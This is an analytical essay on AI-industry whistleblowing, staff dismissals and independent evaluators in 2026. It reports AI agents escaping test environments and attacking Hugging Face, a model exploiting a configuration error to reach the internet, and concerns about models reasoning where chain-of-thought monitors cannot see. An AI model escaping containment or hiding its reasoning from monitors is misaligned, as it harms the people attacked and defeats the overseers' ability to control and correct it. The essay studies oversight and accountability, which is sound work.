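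People's thresholds for speaking out presumably also depend on what they would be saying. More than a thousand people were willing to sign a request for the option to slow down, but far fewer wrote under their own names that their employer's product might kill everybody.

The theory's obvious weakness is that nobody measured these people's thresholds, so one can choose thresholds that make the model fit almost any outcome after the event. The fear was also less hidden than the word "falsification" implies. Amodei had repeatedly warned about dangerous AI, and two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

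### Did the July incident matter more?

A simpler explanation is that people responded to new evidence. Before July, staff were mostly warning about what AI agents might do, but afterwards they could point to agents that had left a test and attacked a real company. A senator could take that attack seriously regardless of how many researchers had spoken out.

Several participants cited such incidents. Marks mentioned models that had hacked their way out of tests and into real companies. Coxon wrote that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements on the pace of development more feasible, according to a translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

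But the incident alone does not explain why so much happened in September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after the staff went public, about two months after the attack. Coxon's posts also reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Other news may have contributed. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its leaders were openly discussing the arrival of AI that could outperform people at most valuable work.

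The two explanations fit together in Granovetter's model. In the earlier group, only one person spoke. If an incident makes the others slightly bolder, lowering each of their thresholds by one, the thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 98. The number of people who have spoken then rises from one to three to five, and eventually to all 100. The other 99 speak only if the incident occurs and someone is willing to speak first.

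The order of events in 2026 roughly supports this combination. In February, resignations without a major incident drew little response from Washington. The July incident led OpenAI to pause some training before Coxon resigned, and much of the new activity in Congress came after he and his colleagues spoke. This is only one sequence of events, and many other things were changing at the same time, but it suggests that the incident did more than the staff statements to change what the companies did, while the statements did more to make politicians respond.

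### What the companies and the government did

Coxon did not prompt OpenAI's first training pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the pause on 18 August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, and linked it to a model's escape from its test environment. On 28 August the company began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI chose when to start and end both pauses. The staff statements may have made the second pause harder to avoid, though the September incident alone is enough to explain it.

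Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, and Altman agreed with him. The essay is not binding. Coxon may have influenced its timing, but Amodei had already signed the July statement, so he had not suddenly changed his mind. Irving thought the proposal was too weak. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own.

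The essay did lead to one change that Anthropic could make without its rivals, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. The team had six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. No law required this, and the terms of such access were contentious. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the staff statements at most helped to expand an existing arrangement. Wiblin thinks such pressure works partly because companies fear that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave. That would give Anthropic a reason to act quickly after two of its senior researchers sided with a man who had just resigned.

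The statements' influence is easier to see in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, arguing that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. Older proposals included the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems and a bill to require a "kill switch" operated by a person. Solender credits the warnings with reviving several existing proposals.

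None of these bills would bind a company until it became law, and in mid-September House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause because China would not.

The federal inquiries were mainly about other things. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so Coxon cannot have prompted it. By the end of September, Senator Hawley had also opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Investigators may be able to force a company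 to produce documents, but an inquiry alone does not make the company change how it trains or tests a model.

The White House accord came on 29 September, 15 days after Trump's "HOAX" post. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The administration also announced an executive order that day, and the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by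 DNI Jay Clayton*).

Trump moved quickly from dismissal to a signing ceremony, which suggests that he felt some political pressure. The staff statements were probably part of that pressure. Amodei's essay, OpenAI's second pause and the approaching elections also added to it, and nobody has published an account of the negotiations that shows how much each one mattered.

By early December, the companies had carried out little of the accord that the public could see. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They were to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" for an independent committee of each board to meet by then to review compliance.

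## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. All three denied it, and Korbak and Balesni said they believed they had been dismissed because of their safety work. Coxon and Robinson, who had left leading AI companies by choice, could explain their own departures, but OpenAI has published very little about its reasons for these dismissals.

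*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the jobs of the three people dismissed. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

### The worry about unreadable reasoning

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. People can read these steps, the *chain of thought*, and sometimes catch misbehaviour in them. For example, an agent that is about to use a stolen password may first write that it has found one. OpenAI's researchers used such records to work out what its agents had done to Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged developers to preserve this "rare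 glimpse into how AI agents make decisions". Their co-authors included Wang and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

But a model can also reason without words. Between one written word and the next, it calculates with long lists of numbers that nobody can read like a sentence. A new design could do more of its reasoning in these calculations and write less down. Balesni feared that companies would make their models "much better at thinking inside their heads", according to the *Journal*'s reconstruction of the affair, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

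A simple calculation shows why this would matter. Suppose a monitor has a 30 per cent chance of noticing something wrong in each written step of a harmful plan, independently of the other steps. If the model writes *m* steps, the chance that the monitor misses the plan is

P(missed) = 0.7ᵐ.

The monitor misses the plan about 3 per cent of the time when the model writes ten steps, and 49 per cent of the time when it writes two. These numbers are invented and assume that the steps are independent, which real steps are not. A model's written steps can also leave out what determined its answer, so reading them was never a complete safeguard.

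In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI's research leaders have since said they agree that the whole industry, including OpenAI, should commit to keeping models monitorable. The two sides' stated positions were therefore similar, although a commitment that needs the whole industry also lets each company wait for the others.

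### From a news article to the 2 p.m. meetings

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but said he was himself worried about starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team interviewed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see Balesni's chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

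Korbak had an official reason to talk to Greenblatt, whom METR had hired as a contractor to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says they communicated on OpenAI's Slack as well as on Signal. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information or any other reporter. METR has since hired him as an employee.

### What each side says

The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. According to Financial Express, they addressed it to OpenAI's board members and three of its safety and advisory bodies. They denied leaking to The Information and have said they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled.

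The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says a manager cited the way he had communicated with METR but did not say which messages were at fault. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he understood as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual property. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

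Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, but nobody did. The executive's messages were mixed with her own on her phone. She says she opened a sensitive one by mistake in September and told the executive at once.

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a note from its research leaders, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgives good-faith mistakes, and generally keeps individual employment matters private. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several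 violations.

Some of OpenAI's later comments fit poorly with the reasons the researchers say managers gave them. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. She also said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. When OpenAI answered Forlini, it did not link the dismissals to METR. The researchers may have misunderstood what managers told them, or managers may have given reasons that the company does not want to defend. Or OpenAI may have objected to something close to what the researchers describe, such as the content of Korbak's messages to METR rather than the fact that he sent them.

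### Why outsiders cannot settle the motive

The same act can be both a safety consultation and a leak. An expert who reads a proposal to avoid a certain kind of design learns which designs worry its author, and perhaps which ones his employer is considering. Balesni could remove every technical detail in good faith, and a security officer could still conclude that he had revealed confidential information. Whether he broke a rule depends on the rule's wording and the extent of his permission, and OpenAI has published neither.

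The timing also fits both accounts, because the dismissals followed both a leak inquiry and months of objections. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Balesni's recollection that in his last week he asked colleagues why outside auditors still had to negotiate for access that Altman had publicly promised. But someone who objects that often would have objected shortly before his dismissal, whatever the reason for it.

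Wiblin thinks the weak and differing reasons made OpenAI's explanation look like a pretext. Bayes' rule gives a way to judge how much such a clue is worth:

odds of retaliation after the clue = odds before × P(clue if retaliation) / P(clue if misconduct).

The simultaneous meetings are almost no evidence of retaliation, because a company that had caught three leakers would also want to stop them from warning one another. The differing reasons given for the dismissals are stronger evidence, although three people can break three different rules. If such differing reasons are twice as likely when a company is retaliating as when it is not, a reader who initially put the chance of retaliation at 50 per cent should raise it to 67 per cent, while one who began at 20 per cent should raise it only to 33 per cent.

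The *New York Times* reported that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman in which twenty House Democrats repeated this report. The exchange makes it more plausible that managers resented people who kept raising the subject, but it does not show that they punished anyone for doing so.

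OpenAI may also have acted from both motives. A manager who is tired of a critic may dismiss him for a real but minor breach that would have earned a quieter colleague only a warning. The law has its own tests for such cases, but to an outsider, proof of a breach would not by itself clear OpenAI.

### Evidence that would help

The most useful evidence would be a comparison with other staff. OpenAI's investigators interviewed more people than the three the company dismissed. Retaliation would look much more likely if some of the others had used Signal with outside researchers in the same way, had never criticised the company and had kept their jobs, whereas OpenAI's account would be more credible if it had dismissed such a person too. Korbak says disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley, so there should be other staff who used them and could be compared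 with the three.

Internal messages could also show whether managers discussed getting rid of the three before 1 September. If they did, the leak inquiry cannot be the whole explanation. Investigators could compare what Greenblatt received with what The Information published, but proof that there was or wasn't a leak may have been lost with the disappearing messages. The written rules in force that summer would show whether the policies were as clear as OpenAI says. The researchers wrote in their letter that the company was still working out its procedures while it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

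In the letter of 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why the company considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November but could not compel OpenAI to answer. Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

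California may obtain related documents through the courts. It sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes to a culture that puts rapid development before safety. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had been open about the attack and would keep working with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The suit concerns the company's safeguards rather than the dismissals, but the two overlap if managers disregarded warnings about monitoring.

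Many people judged the dismissals before seeing evidence. On the day the news broke, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner complaining that Altman was allegedly firing the people hired to keep the public safe. Casar's letter refers to "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. That description is meant to help the researchers, but it accepts part of OpenAI's case. The researchers say they leaked nothing, argued inside the company and spoke to outsiders with its permission. On that account, they were internal dissenters until their letter of 8 October.

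### Aschenbrenner and the "adult mode" executive

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In the spring of 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew what they had allegedly leaked.

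Aschenbrenner later gave his side, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and algorithmic secrets from spies, particularly Chinese ones, and he sent it to the board after a serious security incident. He says human resources gave him a formal warning for sending it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI accused him of leaking a brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he considered sensitive. He also says the company questioned him about his team's loyalty and told him it was dismissing him rather than just warning him "because of the security memo".

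If OpenAI did tell Aschenbrenner that, it is stronger evidence of retaliation than anything now public about the 2026 dismissals, because it directly connects the penalty to the complaint. But his own account is the only source for it, and a spokeswoman later told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. His case closely resembles Balesni's, because each man shared an edited document with outside safety researchers and believed he had removed the secrets. Aschenbrenner had also been asking for tighter security, which makes it odd to accuse him of carelessness.

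OpenAI dismissed the executive who opposed ChatGPT's erotic "adult mode" in January 2026. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. In her case the alleged offence and the criticism were separate acts, so witnesses could in principle establish whether the offence took place, though not so easily whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for it.

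Taken together, these cases prove little about whether OpenAI dismisses people for their criticism without a count of the critics who stayed. If 200 employees regularly argued for more caution and OpenAI dismissed 1 per cent of its staff for misconduct each year, two of those critics would lose their jobs in an average year even if no manager held their views against them. In about one year in three, the number would be three or more. The three dismissals of October 2026 also came out of a single investigation, so they are closer to one event than to three independent ones. Testing for retaliation would require comparing the dismissal rate of critics with that of similar colleagues, using records that only OpenAI has.

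### The effect on colleagues

The dismissals can make the remaining staff more careful even if they do not know the motive. They know that three colleagues who worked with outside safety groups lost their jobs on the same afternoon, and that OpenAI will not say exactly what the three did. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and no independent survey of OpenAI's staff has tested the claim. But it is consistent with research on organisational silence and with the case of the General Motors inspector who kept quiet after seeing what had happened to his predecessor.

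OpenAI's silence about its reasons probably makes the effect worse. An employee deciding whether to discuss a worry with an outside evaluator will weigh the good it might do against the chance of being dismissed for it and what she would lose. If she has $1 million in equity still to earn, raising that chance from 1 to 5 per cent raises her expected loss from $10,000 to $50,000. If she knew that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak for sending a particular secret to a particular person, she could avoid doing the same, and her own risk would hardly change. Because she does not know, she has to treat every similar conversation as risky.

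The dismissals may also have removed the people who speak up early, on whom Granovetter's model depends, since Balesni, Korbak and Wang had been willing to object before others did. Wang had signed a staff letter that summer calling for an international effort to slow AI development. Asking to see personal phones could also deter people, including those who only complain to friends.

OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing its rules on contact with outside researchers, with examples of what staff may share and on which apps. Korbak has asked for clear rules of this kind. A company that dismissed people purely for leaking would lose little by publishing them, and its remaining staff would know what was allowed.

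### The case for secrecy

Any developer would investigate a leak about the design of its best model. The design is very valuable to competitors, and a company that tolerated leaks would soon stop telling its safety staff anything important, as Joshua Achiam warned in 2024. Anthropic also guards against such leaks. When it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's in October, it told its own employees not to share model architectures with them, because the risk of a leak was too high.

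Secrecy about model designs can serve safety. If a design makes models more capable but their reasoning harder to read, news that it works could push every rival to copy it, which is the race Pachocki said he feared. A safety researcher might reasonably want such a design kept secret. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company is giving up its ability to read its models' reasoning. The three researchers' concern was about the subject that OpenAI and Anthropic both most want to keep from outsiders, so almost any frank discussion of it with an independent expert would come close to breaching confidentiality.

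The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to place assessors inside the company. All three researchers criticised the terms as a retreat from what Altman had promised. One of the terms affects staff who want to raise a concern. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, described an arrangement in which OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it has a process for confirming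 what they learn informally.

This at least gives employees a rule, which Korbak and his colleagues say they lacked. It also means an employee who is not on the list cannot give an assessor details of a problem without OpenAI learning of the contact.

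## Outside evaluators and critics who depend on the companies

A third-party evaluator that criticises a developer may lose access to the models it tests. Academics and campaigners who learn of a safety problem may also want something from the company, such as a job or a hearing for their ideas. Any of them may therefore keep quiet about the problem or describe it more mildly than they otherwise would.

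### What outsiders need from the companies

External evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body it had previously worked with, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

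Contracts limit what evaluators may publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public summary. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly ask for such terms, but a trade secret may also be the fact an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

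METR depends less on the companies for money than one might expect. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts access to models and free use of them, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Other evaluators may be less financially secure. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who questions who will pay for the work and thinks evaluators still lack a viable business model.

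An academic who criticizes AI companies may later work for one. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists economists and philosophers who had recently left universities for AI companies. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in fields such as economics and philosophy. The prospect of such a job can affect what a professor writes even if no company has made her an offer. But a critic who joins a company may do so because she sincerely thinks she can do more good there, rather than for the money.

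### The case for working in private

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI in June 2026, makes that argument. According to Hashim, Ball thinks that people cannot see the frontier of AI without "going in", and that decisions inside the companies will matter more than most people realise.

METR gives a different reason for cooperating. Developers share information about serious incidents voluntarily, so a report that embarrasses one developer may discourage others from inviting outside evaluators. METR therefore tries to keep good working relationships with developers and to avoid penalising them for being open.

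Cooperation with companies has produced results that public criticism could not. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic showed it both the full text and the public version. METR asked for more evidence, both documents went through several revisions, and METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. Readers at least knew that an outsider had seen the redacted passages. In another project, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. It makes sense to tell a company about such vulnerabilities before disclosing them publicly.

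The weakness of this argument is that it applies again every time. Suppose an evaluator is considering whether to leave a damaging finding out of a report. It expects to carry out *n* more assessments, each worth as much to the public as that finding, and publishing the finding would add *d* to the chance of losing them all. On these assumptions it should leave the finding out whenever

*dn* > 1.

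If an evaluator expects to do ten more assessments, and publishing a damaging finding adds a 15 per cent risk of losing them all, the expected loss is 1.5 assessments, so the evaluator leaves the finding out. It will make the same choice next time, when nine remain. But if each later report also omits its most damaging finding, those reports are worth less than the calculation assumed.

METR has acknowledged making some compromises of this kind. It explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers, that it had tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies" on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, but a regulator, or a researcher choosing an employer, might want such comparisons most of all. A reader commenting below the report points out that companies could leave the process silently at any time, and that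 METR set a high bar for contesting the companies' redactions.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, METR published its view of how independent researchers should investigate serious incidents involving AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The next day, it agreed to a much narrower inquiry into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

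METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The investigators could ask what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation worked. OpenAI had already disclosed that related behaviour occurred during training as early as May, before the agreed period. The investigators therefore could not ask whether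 OpenAI had known about the problem and not acted on it.

OpenAI also supplied all the evidence. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 records of individual agents, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it added 1,196 more, which it chose with a simpler search for agents that had used their main communication channel. The investigators then took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had records for the agents that wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This was a good check on OpenAI's selection, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

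The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. Most of the records were too long to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR warned that it could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for this. That was less than 1 per cent of what METR had recently raised, so METR could probably have paid for it itself, but only OpenAI could provide the records.

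According to Hindustan Times, people inside OpenAI disagreed about the scope. The company said Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep third parties from seeing its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI later dismissed, says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except an outline of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR said that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

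The edits to the wording are harder to assess than marked redactions, which at least show readers that something is missing. METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In an unusually frank footnote, it admitted that its fear of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings. Readers therefore know that the report may be milder than it would otherwise have been, but they cannot tell which passages were affected.

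OpenAI published its 37-page report and METR its 91-page report on the same day, 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not vouch for it. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI credits the outside assessment with informing its own analysis. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not grant it.

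Yet the restricted report had a large effect. Jacob Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had shaken him, and he resigned from Anthropic days later. If METR had refused OpenAI's terms, he and everyone else would have had only OpenAI's account.

In October METR reported on another project, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found new vulnerabilities, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. OpenAI would have good reason to hide a weakness it had not yet repaired, but readers cannot tell whether the missing findings were dangerous or merely embarrassing. OpenAI could help them tell by promising to publish each finding by a fixed date that leaves time for repairs.

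### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Amodei promised that embedded evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

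The agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October was closer to Amodei's promise. According to CNA, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. METR's staff can also use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. At OpenAI, the investigators had to request data, so they first had to know or guess that it existed.

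The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Each exclusion has an ordinary justification but could hide a kind of problem that has mattered elsewhere. Without customer data, an evaluator would struggle to find users in distress like those OpenAI overlooked in 2025. Meta's researchers were allegedly advised to involve lawyers in sensitive studies so that privilege would protect the results, and another company could do the same to keep a study from its evaluator. Architecture affects whether people can still read a model's reasoning.

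Most evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest do narrow reviews and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at that level. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after SecureBio reviews a chapter of the company's latest risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps approval rights while new evaluators learn how its models work and build a relationship with it. This is a reasonable way to limit early mistakes, but it means an evaluator must impress the company it is judging before it can publish criticism without that company's permission.

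UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners.

### Staff who censor themselves before reviewers

An evaluator with good access to documents still needs employees to explain them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists employees' self-censorship as a practical obstacle to checking whether a developer follows its own safety policy. It also cites earlier research suggesting that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. An outside review can therefore find problems that internal channels miss, if employees feel able to talk.

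A rough calculation shows how much candour matters. Suppose a share *k* of staff know of a problem, and each of them would mention it in an interview with probability *s*. If a reviewer interviews nine people at random, the chance that at least one mentions it is

1 − (1 − *ks*)⁹.

If a fifth of the staff know about the problem and all of them would tell the reviewer, the reviewer has an 87 per cent chance of hearing about it. If only a quarter of them would, the chance falls to 37 per cent. It could fall further if managers choose whom the reviewer meets.

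Homewood and colleagues recommend methods from auditing: choosing a competent reviewer, appointing an internal liaison, and dividing and monitoring the reviewer's duties. They offer these as remedies for several difficulties, including cost and leaks, though some could make self-censorship worse. A skilled interviewer may well put people at ease, but a liaison who arranges every meeting knows who attended, and a log of the files a reviewer opened may reveal which employee mentioned them.

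METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which deals with the problem more directly. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This advance permission may reassure people who know that OpenAI dismissed staff after a dispute over their contact with outsiders.

Companies have reason to watch their evaluators. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models in 2026, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would have a developer's employees observe embedded evaluators as they work. This might prevent leaks, but few employees would describe their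 manager's mistakes to an evaluator while a colleague was observing.

### Testers who have no agreement

Many researchers test AI models without any arrangement with the developer, by using the same products as everyone else. They can publish what they like, but the developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use.

In 2024 more than 200 researchers asked OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies for a *safe harbor*, a promise not to punish responsible testing, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. The signatories included Percy Liang of Stanford and the journalist Julia Angwin. They argued that rules against misuse were discouraging research into it. For example, testing whether a chatbot will produce dangerous instructions requires asking for them, which may break the rules. They also wanted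 a direct way to report faults, so that researchers would not have to embarrass companies on social media to get a response.

Independent testers still seem to lack dependable protection. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a second public letter, published in September 2026, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Reuters reported the following month that independent reviews still had no agreed standards or supporting legislation. The second letter mainly concerns evaluators who work with the companies, so it does not prove that the first one failed. But those evaluators' new agreements do little for a graduate student with an ordinary account. A company's voluntary promise of protection would help her, but the company could withdraw it after an embarrassing result, which is the main argument for putting the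 protection into law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Access to a company's plans can be as valuable to an outside critic as access to its models. In 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law on AI, and the text leaked. People who receive such a draft may hesitate to criticize it publicly for fear that the company will not show them the next one. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, complained that the private approach had made it hard for insiders and outsiders to object.

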